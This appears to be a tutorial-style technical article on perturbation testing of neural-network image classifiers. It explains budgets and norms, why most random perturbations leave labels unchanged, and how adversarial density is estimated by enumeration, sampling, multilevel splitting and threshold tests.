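# Inconsequential perturbations in the robustness testing of neural networks, and how to prune them

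## What a perturbation test does and why it cannot try everything

Robustness testing checks whether a neural network's answer stays the same after a small change to its input, called a perturbation. A tester takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, alters some pixels or words, runs the network again and compares the two answers. Developers run these tests because inputs in real use are affected by fog, dirt on the lens and typing errors, and because people sometimes tamper with them on purpose. Even a small image has far more possible perturbations than any computer can test, and most of them do not change the answer. Perturbation pruning discards these inconsequential perturbations, ideally without discarding any that reveal a real failure.

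### Scores, labels and the margin

The simplest network to test is a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits takes an image and computes ten raw scores, called logits, one for each digit. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Suppose an image of a 7 scores 9.0 for "7", 6.5 for "9" and less for every other digit. The label is "7", and the margin (the chosen class's score minus the runner-up's) is 2.5. A perturbation that lowers the score for "7" by 1.0 and raises the score for "9" by 1.0 shrinks the margin to 0.5, but the label stays the same because it changes only when the margin falls below zero.

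Definitions vary a little. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, subtract the strongest competitor's score from the true class's score. They consider only images that the network classifies correctly before any change, and on those images the two definitions give the same number. They also keep the competitor fixed, so in the example above they would still compare "7" with "9" even if a perturbation lifted "2" above both. This shortcut can miss a change of label. Huang and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the competitor chosen afresh for every perturbed image.

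### How large a change may be

Any image of a 7 becomes an image of something else if the tester changes enough of it, so a test needs a limit. That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. Measuring a perturbation against it takes a norm, a rule that turns the whole change into one number. Three norms are common. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, with values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), they work as follows:

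- L0 is the number of pixels that change. A budget of 1 permits turning one background pixel white and nothing more.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget of 0.25 permits changing one pixel by 0.25, or all 784 pixels by about 0.009 each.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A budget of 0.01 permits making every pixel lighter or darker by up to 0.01, all at once.

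The L∞ budget looks the most restrictive of the three and allows changes that a person would hardly see, but many small effects can add up, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. If each of the 784 pixel changes lowers the margin by only 0.004, together they lower it by about 3.1, which is more than the 7's original margin of 2.5. *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) applies a version of the L0 budget to text, treating a sentence as a row of words and letting an attacker replace at most a given number of them.

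The choice of ε can decide which model looks better. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested models at values of ε other than the one prescribed by a widely used ranking of robust models. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, 17 models moved at least five places in the ranking under the L2 norm. The researchers recommend plotting accuracy against a range of ε values, as guidelines for the field have long advised.

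Norms suit deliberate tampering better than changes caused by weather. Fog, for example, changes nearly every pixel by a large amount but may still leave a dog easy to recognise. For such changes, testers use severity scales. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known one, ImageNet-C, which has 15 types of corruption (blur, fog, snow, sensor noise and so on) at five levels each. A higher level of blur smears each pixel over a wider area. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds a scale for dead pixels, in which levels 1 to 5 blank out each pixel with a probability of 1, 3, 7, 13 and 22 per cent respectively.

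Severity levels are comparable only within the same scale. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compared two software implementations both called "Gaussian blur" and found that their levels 1 to 5 did not match. Level 3 of one corruption may likewise distort an image far more than level 3 of another. A budget of "severity 3 or less" across several corruptions therefore limits distortion less precisely than an L2 budget of 0.25, and a tester should measure the distortion as well as report the level.

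### Two meanings of "adversarial perturbation"

The literature uses this phrase for two different things, and much confusion about wasted tests comes from mixing them up.

*AESOP* (2023), a study of attacks that change a single pixel, defines an adversarial perturbation as any vector of changes that could be added to an image, whether or not it has an effect. A plainer name is "candidate perturbation", meaning a change within the budget that a test could try and whose effect is not yet known.

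Elsewhere the phrase means a change optimised to cause an error. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes attackers who modify an input so that it stays close to the original but the model makes the prediction they want. An algorithm usually finds the change, and *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) divides these algorithms into two families. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Maximum-confidence attacks look for the change within a set size limit that makes the network most confident in a wrong label.

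The claim that most perturbations are inconsequential applies to candidate perturbations, not to optimised ones, since a successful attack is consequential by definition. The claim also does not imply that a network is safe. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average-case robustness, which concerns the typical perturbation, from worst-case robustness, which concerns the most damaging one. A network can do well on average even if one candidate in a billion makes it fail.

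### Four levels of consequence

Whether a perturbation matters depends on the tester's criterion. For example, one frame from a car's front camera shows a small delivery van parked in the lane ahead. The answer key accepts either "van" or "truck", and the network's scores are 6.0 for "van", 5.2 for "truck" and 3.1 for "billboard".

1. *The score moves.* A slight darkening lowers "van" to 5.8. The label stays the same.
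2. *The label changes.* A little blur puts "truck" just above "van". The new label is still acceptable.
3. *The label becomes wrong.* Fog puts "billboard" on top. The car's radar still registers an obstacle, however, and the car brakes in time.
4. *The whole system fails.* In a car that brakes on the camera's label alone, the same fog ends in a collision.

The levels do not nest perfectly. If the car's software brakes only when the score for "van" exceeds 5.9, the slight darkening is enough to cause a crash without changing the label. This is one reason researchers study system-level failures separately.

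Researchers often publish measures that work at different levels without pointing this out. Hendrycks and Dietterich use an error rate for ImageNet-C, which counts wrong labels. For a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, they use a "flip probability", which counts changes of label whether or not either label is right. It compares successive frames of a slowly changing image or, for noise, the clean image with each noisy copy. The change from "van" to "truck" raises the flip probability but does not change the error rate.

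An error rate also counts images that the network labelled wrongly both before and after the perturbation, even though the perturbation did not cause those errors. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, correct for this on average by dividing accuracy on perturbed images by accuracy on clean ones. For deciding which individual perturbations to keep, it is cleaner to drop the images that were mislabelled before perturbation, as Huang and colleagues do, because a perturbation is consequential only if it causes the failure, at the level the tester has chosen.

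### The count

We can count the candidate perturbations for the same digit image, now stored in the usual way with 256 possible values per pixel. A one-pixel perturbation changes one of 784 pixels to one of the 255 values it does not already have, so there are 784 × 255 = 199,920 of them. For two pixels, there are 306,936 possible pairs and 255 × 255 ways to change each pair. The table assumes that the network processes 10,000 images a second.

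| Pixels changed | Candidate perturbations | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199,920 | 20 seconds |
| 2 | about 2.0 × 10^10 | 23 days |
| 3 | about 1.3 × 10^15 | about 4,200 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would still need four years to finish the last row for one image. An L∞ budget allows even more versions. If every pixel may go up by one grey level, go down by one or stay the same, an image with no pure black or white pixels has 3^784 versions, a number with 375 digits.

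One-pixel changes are few enough to try in full, and *AESOP* reports doing so for all 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. (Its count of 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 inputs per image includes 784 copies of the original, because the 256 values tried for each pixel include the one it already has.) One of the networks had an ordinary error rate of 0.22 per cent, but a one-pixel change altered the label for 2.16 per cent of the images, about ten times as many. For the remaining 98 per cent, some 200,000 runs per image found no change that altered the label.

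Severity scales reduce the number of tests by replacing a continuum with a few levels, but combining perturbations increases it again. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three perturbations (scale, contrast and blur) with six levels each, including zero. That makes 216 combinations, or 916 if the order of application matters, and each combination must be tested on a whole set of images. The same calculation for all 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C gives 6^15, or about 470 billion, combinations. Testing a single image on all of them would take eighteen months at the speed assumed above.

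A tester can search for failures with an optimiser instead of enumerating perturbations, which takes far less computation. The combined attacks that Scionis and colleagues assemble use between 4,000 and 12,000 passes through the network per image, and they can search budgets that nobody could enumerate. However, an optimiser can fail to find a failure that exists. Huang and colleagues attacked 42 image networks with projected gradient descent, a method that repeatedly shifts the input in the direction that lowers the margin fastest and pulls it back whenever it leaves the budget. One network kept the right label on 60.1 per cent of the images it had classified correctly when the attack ran for 10 steps, but on only 8.4 per cent when it ran for 200. The longer attack raised the computing time for the whole pool from about 2 GPU-hours to 41. A tester who had stopped at 10 steps would have recorded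 hundreds of images as safe when they were not. Mathematical proof can rule out failures for some sets of inputs, but it has drawbacks of its own.

### Pruning, and the order of work

Perturbation pruning removes candidate perturbations from a test, or failing ones from a report, because they add nothing. Network pruning, which Piras and colleagues survey under the name "adversarial pruning", removes weights from the model to make it smaller.

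Laugros and colleagues give an early example of pruning perturbations, and of its risk. They began with 17 types of image corruption and kept ten. They dropped five as duplicates, because a network trained to withstand one kind of noise also withstood the other kinds, and the same held for blur. They dropped JPEG compression and quantisation (the rounding of pixel values) as harmless, because the network kept more than 97 per cent of its clean accuracy under each. This cut-off is sensible for a benchmark that compares models but less suitable for a safety test. The network's clean accuracy was 83 per cent, so a corruption that scores just above the cut-off could still cause a net loss of up to about 25 correct classifications in every thousand images, and a test that omits that corruption would miss those failures.

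The order of the steps therefore matters. The tester first chooses what level of consequence to test for, because a perturbation that is useless at one level may be exactly what the tester needs at another. The tester then runs a random sample of candidates to estimate what share of them reaches that level. If the share is large, there is little reason to prune. Otherwise, the tester prunes, runs the remaining candidates, and reduces the failures to a small number of distinct cases that a developer can study. Finally, the tester audits the pruning by running enough of the discarded candidates to find out what it missed.

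## Why most perturbations leave the output unchanged

Many small changes overturn a label only if most of them move the margin in the same direction. The 784 tiny pixel changes that overturned the label of the handwritten 7 in the previous section all lowered the margin. If each one instead raises or lowers it by 0.004 at random, their effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.11 (0.004 times the square root of 784), far less than the margin of 2.5. The scores move slightly, but the label stays the same.

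### The arithmetic for a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. With two classes and d inputs, the margin is

margin = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where the x's are the input values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A perturbation that adds δᵢ to each input xᵢ changes the margin by the sum of all the wᵢδᵢ, whatever the original image was.

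Under an L∞ budget of ε, each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε. The worst perturbation changes every input by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin then falls by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|), or ε‖w‖₁.

A random-sign perturbation also changes every input by the full ε, but an independent coin toss decides each sign. Its average effect on the margin is zero. Each input contributes a variance of ε²wᵢ², and these variances add because the tosses are independent. The standard deviation of the total effect is therefore ε times the square root of w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d², or ε‖w‖₂, the budget times the L2 norm of the weights.

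A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. Suppose all the weights have the same size c. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by 3,072εc, while the standard deviation of the shift from a random-sign perturbation is only √3,072 εc, or about 55.4εc. Suppose also that a tenth of the worst-case shift, about 307εc, is enough to change the label. A random-sign perturbation then changes the label only if at least 1,690 of its 3,072 signs are harmful. The expected number is 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 28, so this requires a result about 5.5 standard deviations from the average, which has a probability of about 1 in 67 million. At 10,000 perturbed images a second, a tester would need nearly two hours on average to find one such failure for a single photograph.

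Equal weights make a damaging random perturbation least likely. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, describe the opposite extreme, a classifier that uses only its first input, where half of all random-sign perturbations do as much damage as the best attack. They also prove that for weights pointing in a random direction, the ratio of ‖w‖₁ to ‖w‖₂ approaches 0.8 times √d. With 3,072 inputs, that ratio is 44, compared with 55 for equal weights, and the chance in the example rises from 1 in 67 million to about 1 in 200,000. Because modest differences in the weights change the odds by a factor of several hundred, neither figure is reliable for a real network without measurement.

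### The L2 version and curved boundaries

The same result can be shown geometrically. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, and for a linear classifier it is flat. The most efficient attack moves perpendicular to the boundary, straight towards it. In an input space with d dimensions, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction, so it must be about √d times as long as the attack to change the label.

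*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, random noise can be between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times as large as the smallest successful attack if the tester accepts a label change in 1 per cent of random draws. Here d is the number of input dimensions. The paper illustrates this with images of a single vertical or horizontal line. Suppose the images are 50 by 50 pixels, and every pixel is 0.002 brighter in the vertical class and 0.002 darker in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly by adding up all the pixels, without detecting which way the line runs. Changing every pixel by 0.002, an L2 distance of 0.1, is enough to flip the label of any image, but random noise can be at least 15 times as large before it flips the label in 1 per cent of draws.

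Neural networks have curved boundaries, and many more random perturbations could cross a boundary that bends towards the input. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the √d rule still holds if the boundary curves only slightly. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at any point, from either side, without crossing it. A larger radius means a flatter boundary. For purely random noise, their result requires a radius at least 5d times the distance from the input to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is more than 15,000 times the distance, and the radius must be larger still for the result to hold with high confidence. The requirement applies separately to each pair of classes, so a sharp corner where three classes meet does not violate it.

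This condition is hard to check on a full-sized network. The 2016 paper shows two-dimensional slices of three classifiers, in which the boundaries look nearly flat away from the corners. Tests of the rule's predictions give better evidence. Franceschi and colleagues replaced the ball condition with a looser one, which requires the boundary near the input to lie between two parallel planes. They then added uniform noise to 200 photographs and ran them through VGG-19, an image network with 1,000 classes. Their formula closely predicted how much noise it took to change the label in 1.5 per cent of draws. It also predicted that rounding the pixel values would do little harm, and most photographs kept their label when the values were rounded to 3 bits.

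### Attacks near almost every input that random sampling misses

It would be natural to conclude that a network which withstands large random noise has no small adversarial perturbations. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that this does not follow. Their first theorem concerns one input at distance r from a flat boundary. If a tester draws perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius R around the input, the chance that a draw crosses the boundary is at most

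½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

For 3,072 inputs and a ball whose radius is twice the size of the smallest attack, the bound is about 1 in 10^192. It rises to 1 in 10 million at ten times the size and to 27 per cent at fifty times, where it no longer rules out much.

The researchers then showed that nearly every input can be in this position at once. Their model has two classes of data, each spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and a flat boundary halfway between the two centres. In three dimensions, balls with centres 0.2 apart would mostly overlap, so the classifier would be poor. In 3,072 dimensions, however, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre, so nearly every point is about 0.1 from the boundary, on the correct side.

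With these numbers, the theorems give an error rate of at most 1 in 10 million, and all but at most 1 in 10 million points have a perturbation of length 0.2 that makes the classifier wrong. Yet a random perturbation from a ball of radius 0.2 has at most a 1 in 45,000 chance of producing a wrong label. For images with 150,528 inputs, a common size for ImageNet photographs, the chance is at most 1 in 10^227. Attacks also transfer in this model. A perturbation that pushes one point well past the boundary changes the label of almost every other point of the same class, so a tester who finds one should try it on other inputs. Sutton and colleagues extend the results to other data distributions and to wavy boundaries with limited slope.

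These figures need care under an L∞ budget, because changing all d inputs by ε gives a perturbation of L2 length ε√d, which grows with image size. Sutton and colleagues warn that this affects their result. For a linear classifier, a random-sign perturbation changes the output only if it moves the input more than r/ε standard deviations toward the boundary, where r is the L2 distance to the boundary. This threshold does not depend on d. With r = 0.5 and ε = 0.03, it is about 17 standard deviations. With ε = 0.25 it is 2, which random draws exceed about once in 44 tries. Larger images therefore make random failures rarer only if ε shrinks or r grows as the image size increases.

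Trained networks also fail under random noise more often than the flat-boundary bound allows, as the measured rates in the next section show. One likely reason is that Sutton and colleagues estimated r by moving in a single direction, which can overstate the distance to the boundary.

Other proofs concern only the existence of attacks. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of k random numbers into a picture. Suppose a change of length 1 in the numbers moves the picture by at most L. Then, for any classifier in which no class covers more than half of the data, more than 80 per cent of pictures have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 2L. If the data are scaled so that a typical picture has a length of about √k, such a perturbation is small when k is large and L is not. The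 result would apply to human vision too. The researchers note that if people do withstand such changes, real photographs cannot come from a generator of this kind, so the theorem may not describe them.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) makes no such assumption about the data. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and the ones studied here give a yes-or-no answer based on the sign of a single number. For a given input, at least 95 per cent of these networks with random weights, before any training, change their answer after one step along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. For inputs whose values mostly stay away from zero, the step's length is on the order of the input's length divided by √d. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from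 one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function (the non-linear step after each layer). This excludes the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, although Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work there.

In outline, the proof combines three bounds. The output starts within a constant a of zero, the gradient at the starting point has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 over that distance, so following it for 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which carries it past zero.

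A network can have a short adversarial perturbation and still rarely fail under random ones. Sutton and colleagues bound the share of perturbations that cross the decision boundary, while Daniely and Mehalel prove that at least one short perturbation crosses it. The third part of their proof suggests why random noise would miss that perturbation. The gradient hardly changes near the input, and changes less the larger the input is, so the network behaves almost like a linear classifier there. A random perturbation of the same length then has only about 1/√d of the attack's effect, where d is the input dimension.

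### Perturbations with no effect at any size

Random noise nearly always changes the network's scores a little, but some perturbations do not change them at all because one of the layers discards the difference. For example, if a layer averages two pixels, raising one by 0.3 and lowering the other by 0.3 leaves the average and everything computed from it unchanged.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, call these harmless perturbations and calculate how many dimensions they span. A linear layer multiplies its n inputs by a matrix A to produce m outputs. If Aδ = 0, then A(x + δ) = Ax for every input x, however large δ is. These perturbations form a space of n − rank(A) dimensions, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows in A. In trained layers with fewer outputs than inputs, the rows are usually all independent, so the space has n −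 m dimensions. A first layer with 3,072 inputs and 512 outputs would then have 2,560 dimensions of harmless perturbations.

If a layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, and the columns of its matrix are independent, every perturbation of its input changes its output. This is usual in the first layer of an image network. A first layer with 64 filters at full resolution turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536. To study convolutional layers with smaller outputs, Chen and colleagues changed the stride, the distance that a filter moves between readings. Later steps can also make perturbations harmless. ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so changing a negative value has no effect if it stays negative. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch, so changes to the others have no effect as long as they stay smaller. Whether these perturbations are harmless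 depends on the input, and many stop being harmless beyond a certain size.

In a test on ResNet-50, another image network, harmless perturbations changed the outputs by less than 10^−14, which is no more than rounding error, even at 32 times the smallest size tested. Gaussian noise at the smallest size changed them by 0.12.

A random perturbation has practically no chance of being exactly harmless, because the harmless space has fewer dimensions than the full space of perturbations. But any perturbation splits into a harmless part and a part at right angles to it, and only the second part affects the output. With 2,560 harmless dimensions out of 3,072, the harmless part makes up five-sixths of the squared length of random noise on average. Two perturbations that differ only in their harmless part give identical outputs, so a tester needs to run only one of them. Directions that are harmless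 for one model generally do affect another, so a tester has to compute them again after retraining. If the software clips pixel values to the valid range, it also alters the perturbation, which may then no longer be harmless.

### Where the argument fails

Random perturbations often change labels when the budget is large or the input lies near a boundary. In the linear case, increasing the budget has the same effect as reducing the margin, because the frequency of label changes depends only on the margin as a share of the worst-case shift. The table uses the 3,072 equal weights from above.

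| Share of the worst-case shift that changes the label | Standard deviations needed | Chance per random-sign draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 | about 1 in 67 million |
| 5% | 2.8 | about 1 in 350 |
| 2% | 1.1 | about 1 in 7 |
| 1% | 0.55 | about 2 in 7 |

A tenfold increase in the budget moves an image from the first row to the last. Chen and colleagues' measurements on ResNet-50 show the same tendency. Gaussian noise moved the outputs about a fiftieth as far as an attack did at the smallest size, and a little under half as far at 32 times that size.

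Sutton and colleagues also built a model in which the advantage of high dimensions disappears. Each class fills half of a ball, and the flat faces of the two halves touch, leaving no gap between the classes. Random noise of length 0.1 changes the predicted class of about 3 per cent of points, whether the data have a thousand dimensions or a million. A data set with many borderline images may behave more like this model than like the one with a gap, in which case pruning would save less.

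Structured changes may not cancel, because cancelling depends on the pixel changes having independent signs. Fog lightens neighbouring pixels together, and a rotation shifts whole edges. For the line images in the 2015 paper, darkening every pixel by slightly more than 0.002 changes the predicted class of every vertical image, because the classifier relies on total brightness. Random changes of that size would do the same only if nearly all 2,500 signs agreed.

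A structured change is not necessarily dangerous, though. For Gaussian noise that is correlated between pixels, Franceschi and colleagues proved that the √d factor is replaced by one that depends on how much of the noise lies along the weights. This factor is still about √d for weights in no special direction, but it drops to 1 if all the noise lies along the weights. In an experiment with noise only on nearly white pixels, the factor for VGG-19 was mostly between half and twice √d, and it was even higher for some images with large white areas. Fog and rotation fit this theorem poorly because the change they make to each pixel depends on the picture. A tester should run them directly, which takes few runs when the change has only one setting. For example, testing rotations from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps takes 61 runs per image.

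The odds for random draws also do not apply to an optimiser, even one that can use only a few directions. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues picked m directions at random and had an optimiser find the smallest combination of them that changed the label. This perturbation was about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one with all d directions available. With 1 per cent of the directions, or 31 for a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation needs to be only about 10 times the minimum, compared with about 55 times for a single random direction. The average results for four image networks were within 10 per cent of this formula at every value of m tested. In one demonstration, the optimiser could combine only copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random sizes and positions. It found a mixture of these words, too faint to see, that changed the network's label for a photograph to "pineapple".

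## Measuring the share of perturbations that matter

Reports of attacks usually count images, but a tester who wants to know how much pruning could save has to count perturbations. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed the label of 68 per cent of a set of small colour photographs by altering one pixel in each. That figure is the share of photographs for which a search found at least one such change among some 17 billion candidates, not the share of one-pixel changes that fool a network.

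### Counting images and counting perturbations

Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that combines existing candidates into new ones and keeps the better ones. The search began with 400 one-pixel changes and produced another 400 in each of up to 100 rounds. A new candidate replaced its parent if it led the network to assign a higher probability to a chosen wrong class. The researchers ran the search for each of the nine wrong classes and counted a photograph as vulnerable if any run succeeded.

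The search tried at most 363,600 one-pixel changes per photograph. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, and each could take any of 16,777,215 new colours, so the search covered at most about 0.002 per cent of the possible changes. It is unknown how many of the others would have changed the label.

The 68 per cent is an average over three networks on a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that includes rotated, blurred and damaged images. On the original test set, with a more restricted attack, the rates for the three networks were 23, 35 and 31 per cent. On ImageNet photographs, the rate for AlexNet, an older network, was 16 per cent.

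*AESOP* tested every one-pixel change to 10,000 handwritten digits. At least one change was harmful, meaning that it changed the label, for 216 of the digits with the most accurate network and for 102 and 96 with the other two. The study does not state what share of all changes were harmful, but its tables list 3,949 vulnerable pixels, which are positions in a particular image where at least one new value changed the label. Even if all 255 new values changed the label at each of these positions, only about 1 million of the 2 billion possible changes would be harmful.

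| Quantity, for the most accurate network | Share |
|---|---|
| Images with at least one harmful change | 2.16% |
| Harmful changes among all changes to all images | at most 0.05% |
| Harmful changes among all changes to the 216 vulnerable images | at most 2.3% |
| Harmful changes among all changes to the other 9,784 images | 0 |

The tables also show how many consecutive values worked at each pixel, which implies at least 38,000 harmful changes. The true number is between that and 1 million.

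The harmful changes were clustered in both position and value. About 95 per cent of the vulnerable pixels were directly beside, above or below another vulnerable pixel. A similar proportion had ten or more consecutive values that changed the label. The two outermost rings of pixels, which are usually blank, make up 27 per cent of the image but contained only 4 per cent of the vulnerable pixels.

Because of this clustering, a coarser search still works well. When the researchers tried only every tenth value and left out the two outer rings, they found 214 of the 216 vulnerable digits in about a tenth of the time. They had estimated that testing every other pixel in both directions would find 94.5 per cent of the attacks, but when they added this to the coarser search, they found only 167 of the 216 digits, or 77 per cent, probably partly because the search misses any horizontal run of vulnerable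 pixels that lies in a skipped row.

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, found similar clusters in colour photographs. When they moved a successful attack to a neighbouring pixel, it often still worked. They concluded that the weakness lies in the small patches that a network's filters process together, not in single pixels. They also found a one-pixel change that cut the network's confidence in the label "horse" from 99 to 52 per cent without changing the label, an effect that a count of label changes would miss.

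### Adversarial density

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "adversarial density" for the share of inputs around a given input that are adversarial examples. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, had already defined the same quantity as a probability:

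density = P(margin of x + δ < 0).

Here x is the original input and δ is a perturbation drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) still uses this definition, but reports one minus the probability and calls it "probabilistic robustness", so a density of 0.001 becomes a robustness of 0.999.

A density means little unless we know the distribution from which the perturbations were drawn. In the MNIST study, a pixel in the inner 24 by 24 square was about nine times as likely to be vulnerable as one in the two outer rings. A tester who simulates dirt around the edge of a lens would therefore measure a much lower density than one who samples pixels uniformly, even with the same network and images.

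The tester must also decide what counts as a failure. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out that a network that always gives the same wrong answer looks perfectly robust if the test counts only label changes, so they count wrong labels when assessing a whole network.

Averages can hide large differences between images. Wang and colleagues note that a small group of fragile inputs usually accounts for most of the average. They found that one random perturbation per image was often enough to estimate this average, because the errors cancel out over a large data set. However, one perturbation per image cannot show which images are fragile.

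### Enumeration and plain sampling

Enumeration gives the exact density, but it is practical only for small sets, such as the one-pixel changes to an image of a digit. For larger sets, the simplest method is to draw N perturbations at random, test the network on each and divide the number of failures by N. If the true density is p, the relative error of this estimate (its standard deviation as a share of p) is about 1/√(pN) when p is small. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore requires about a hundred failures (pN = 100), however rare failures are.

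For a density of one in a million, that means 100 million samples. At the 10,000 images a second assumed earlier, the test would take 2.8 hours for a single image. A quick trial of 10,000 samples would probably not reveal how many are needed, because it would contain no failures 99 per cent of the time. A sample with no failures gives only an upper limit on the density.

### Multilevel splitting

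Webb and colleagues adapted a method from 1951, originally used to estimate how many particles pass through a material. Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. In a version that keeps a quarter of the sample at each stage, it works as follows:

1. Draw a few thousand perturbations at random and record the margin that each one leaves.
2. Find the value that a quarter of these margins fall below. This is the first level.
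3. Discard the other three-quarters of the perturbations, and copy the survivors at random until the sample is back to its full size.
4. Move each copy through a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the budget or lifts the margin back above the level. This spreads the copies out among all the perturbations below the level.
5. Set a new level that a quarter of the copies fall below, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

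The density is the product of the fractions that passed each level. If a quarter passes each of ten levels, the density is 0.25^10, or about one in a million (9.5 × 10^−7), although no level requires sampling an event rarer than one in four.

The saving depends on the density. With N independent samples, the estimate of a one-in-four fraction has a relative variance of 3/N. Over ten levels, these variances add up to 30/N, so a relative error of 10 per cent (a relative variance of 0.01) requires 3,000 samples per level. The table assumes 100 steps for every copy at each level, and every step requires a run of the network.

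| Density | Plain sampling | Levels | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 runs (10 seconds) | 5 | 600,000 runs (1 minute) |
| about 1 in a million | 100 million runs (2.8 hours) | 10 | 2.7 million runs (5 minutes) |
| about 1 in a billion | 100 billion runs (116 days) | 15 | 6.3 million runs (11 minutes) |

Plain sampling is faster for common failures, so it makes sense to start with it. The accuracy of splitting depends heavily on the number of steps. On MNIST, Webb and colleagues got acceptable accuracy with 250 steps and high accuracy with 1,000, and CIFAR-10 needed more. With 1,000 steps and a failure density of one in a million, splitting would take 27 million runs, about a quarter as many as plain sampling. At one in a billion, it would take less than a thousandth as many.

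Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had written 500 properties for this network, and formal proof could show that it violated 172 of them, each for at least one input. Splitting, which here kept a tenth of the sample at each level, found a violation of each one. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest violations, even with 10 billion samples. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

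For the other 328 properties, both methods correctly estimated zero. Without a stopping rule, splitting would never finish in these cases, because the levels would keep approaching zero. The program therefore returns zero once its running estimate falls below a preset floor.

A density also gives more information than a yes-or-no verdict. In another experiment, the researchers tracked a digit classifier while training it to withstand L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. Its density of failures at 0.2 fell, but its robustness at 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. A test at 0.1 alone would not have revealed this decline.

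Splitting needs the network's scores, so it does not work on a system that returns only a label. It also relies on the margin falling gradually as perturbations approach a failure, so it can miss a small region of failures surrounded by perturbations with high margins.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose a different way to concentrate on failures. Their algorithm first computes a region that contains every failure and usually many harmless inputs too. It then uses importance sampling, which draws more samples from that region and corrects the estimate for this bias. Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it scales poorly with the number of input dimensions.

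### Testing against a threshold

Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether the density is below an agreed limit. Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO for this. The user sets a threshold (for example, 10 per cent), a tolerance (0.1 percentage points) and an acceptable chance of error (1 per cent). With these settings, the tool must return "yes" if the density is at most 10 per cent and "no" if it is above 10.1 per cent, and be right at least 99 per cent of the time. Between those values, either answer is acceptable.

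With these settings, the standard method of estimating the density would take 55 million samples, whatever the density is. But if the true density is 30 per cent, a few thousand samples are enough to show that it is well above 10 per cent.

PROVERO takes advantage of this by first running the checks that need the fewest samples. One check tests whether the density is closer to zero than to 10 per cent, and another tests whether it is closer to 100 per cent than to 10.1 per cent. By the paper's formula, the two together need fewer than 200 samples. If either gives a clear result, the tool stops. Otherwise it halves both intervals by moving their outer ends towards the threshold, and draws larger samples. Only a density very close to the threshold requires about as many samples as the standard method. The tool also divides the 1 per cent chance of error among all the checks it might run, so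 that repeated testing does not raise the total. In the example with a true density of 30 per cent, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples.

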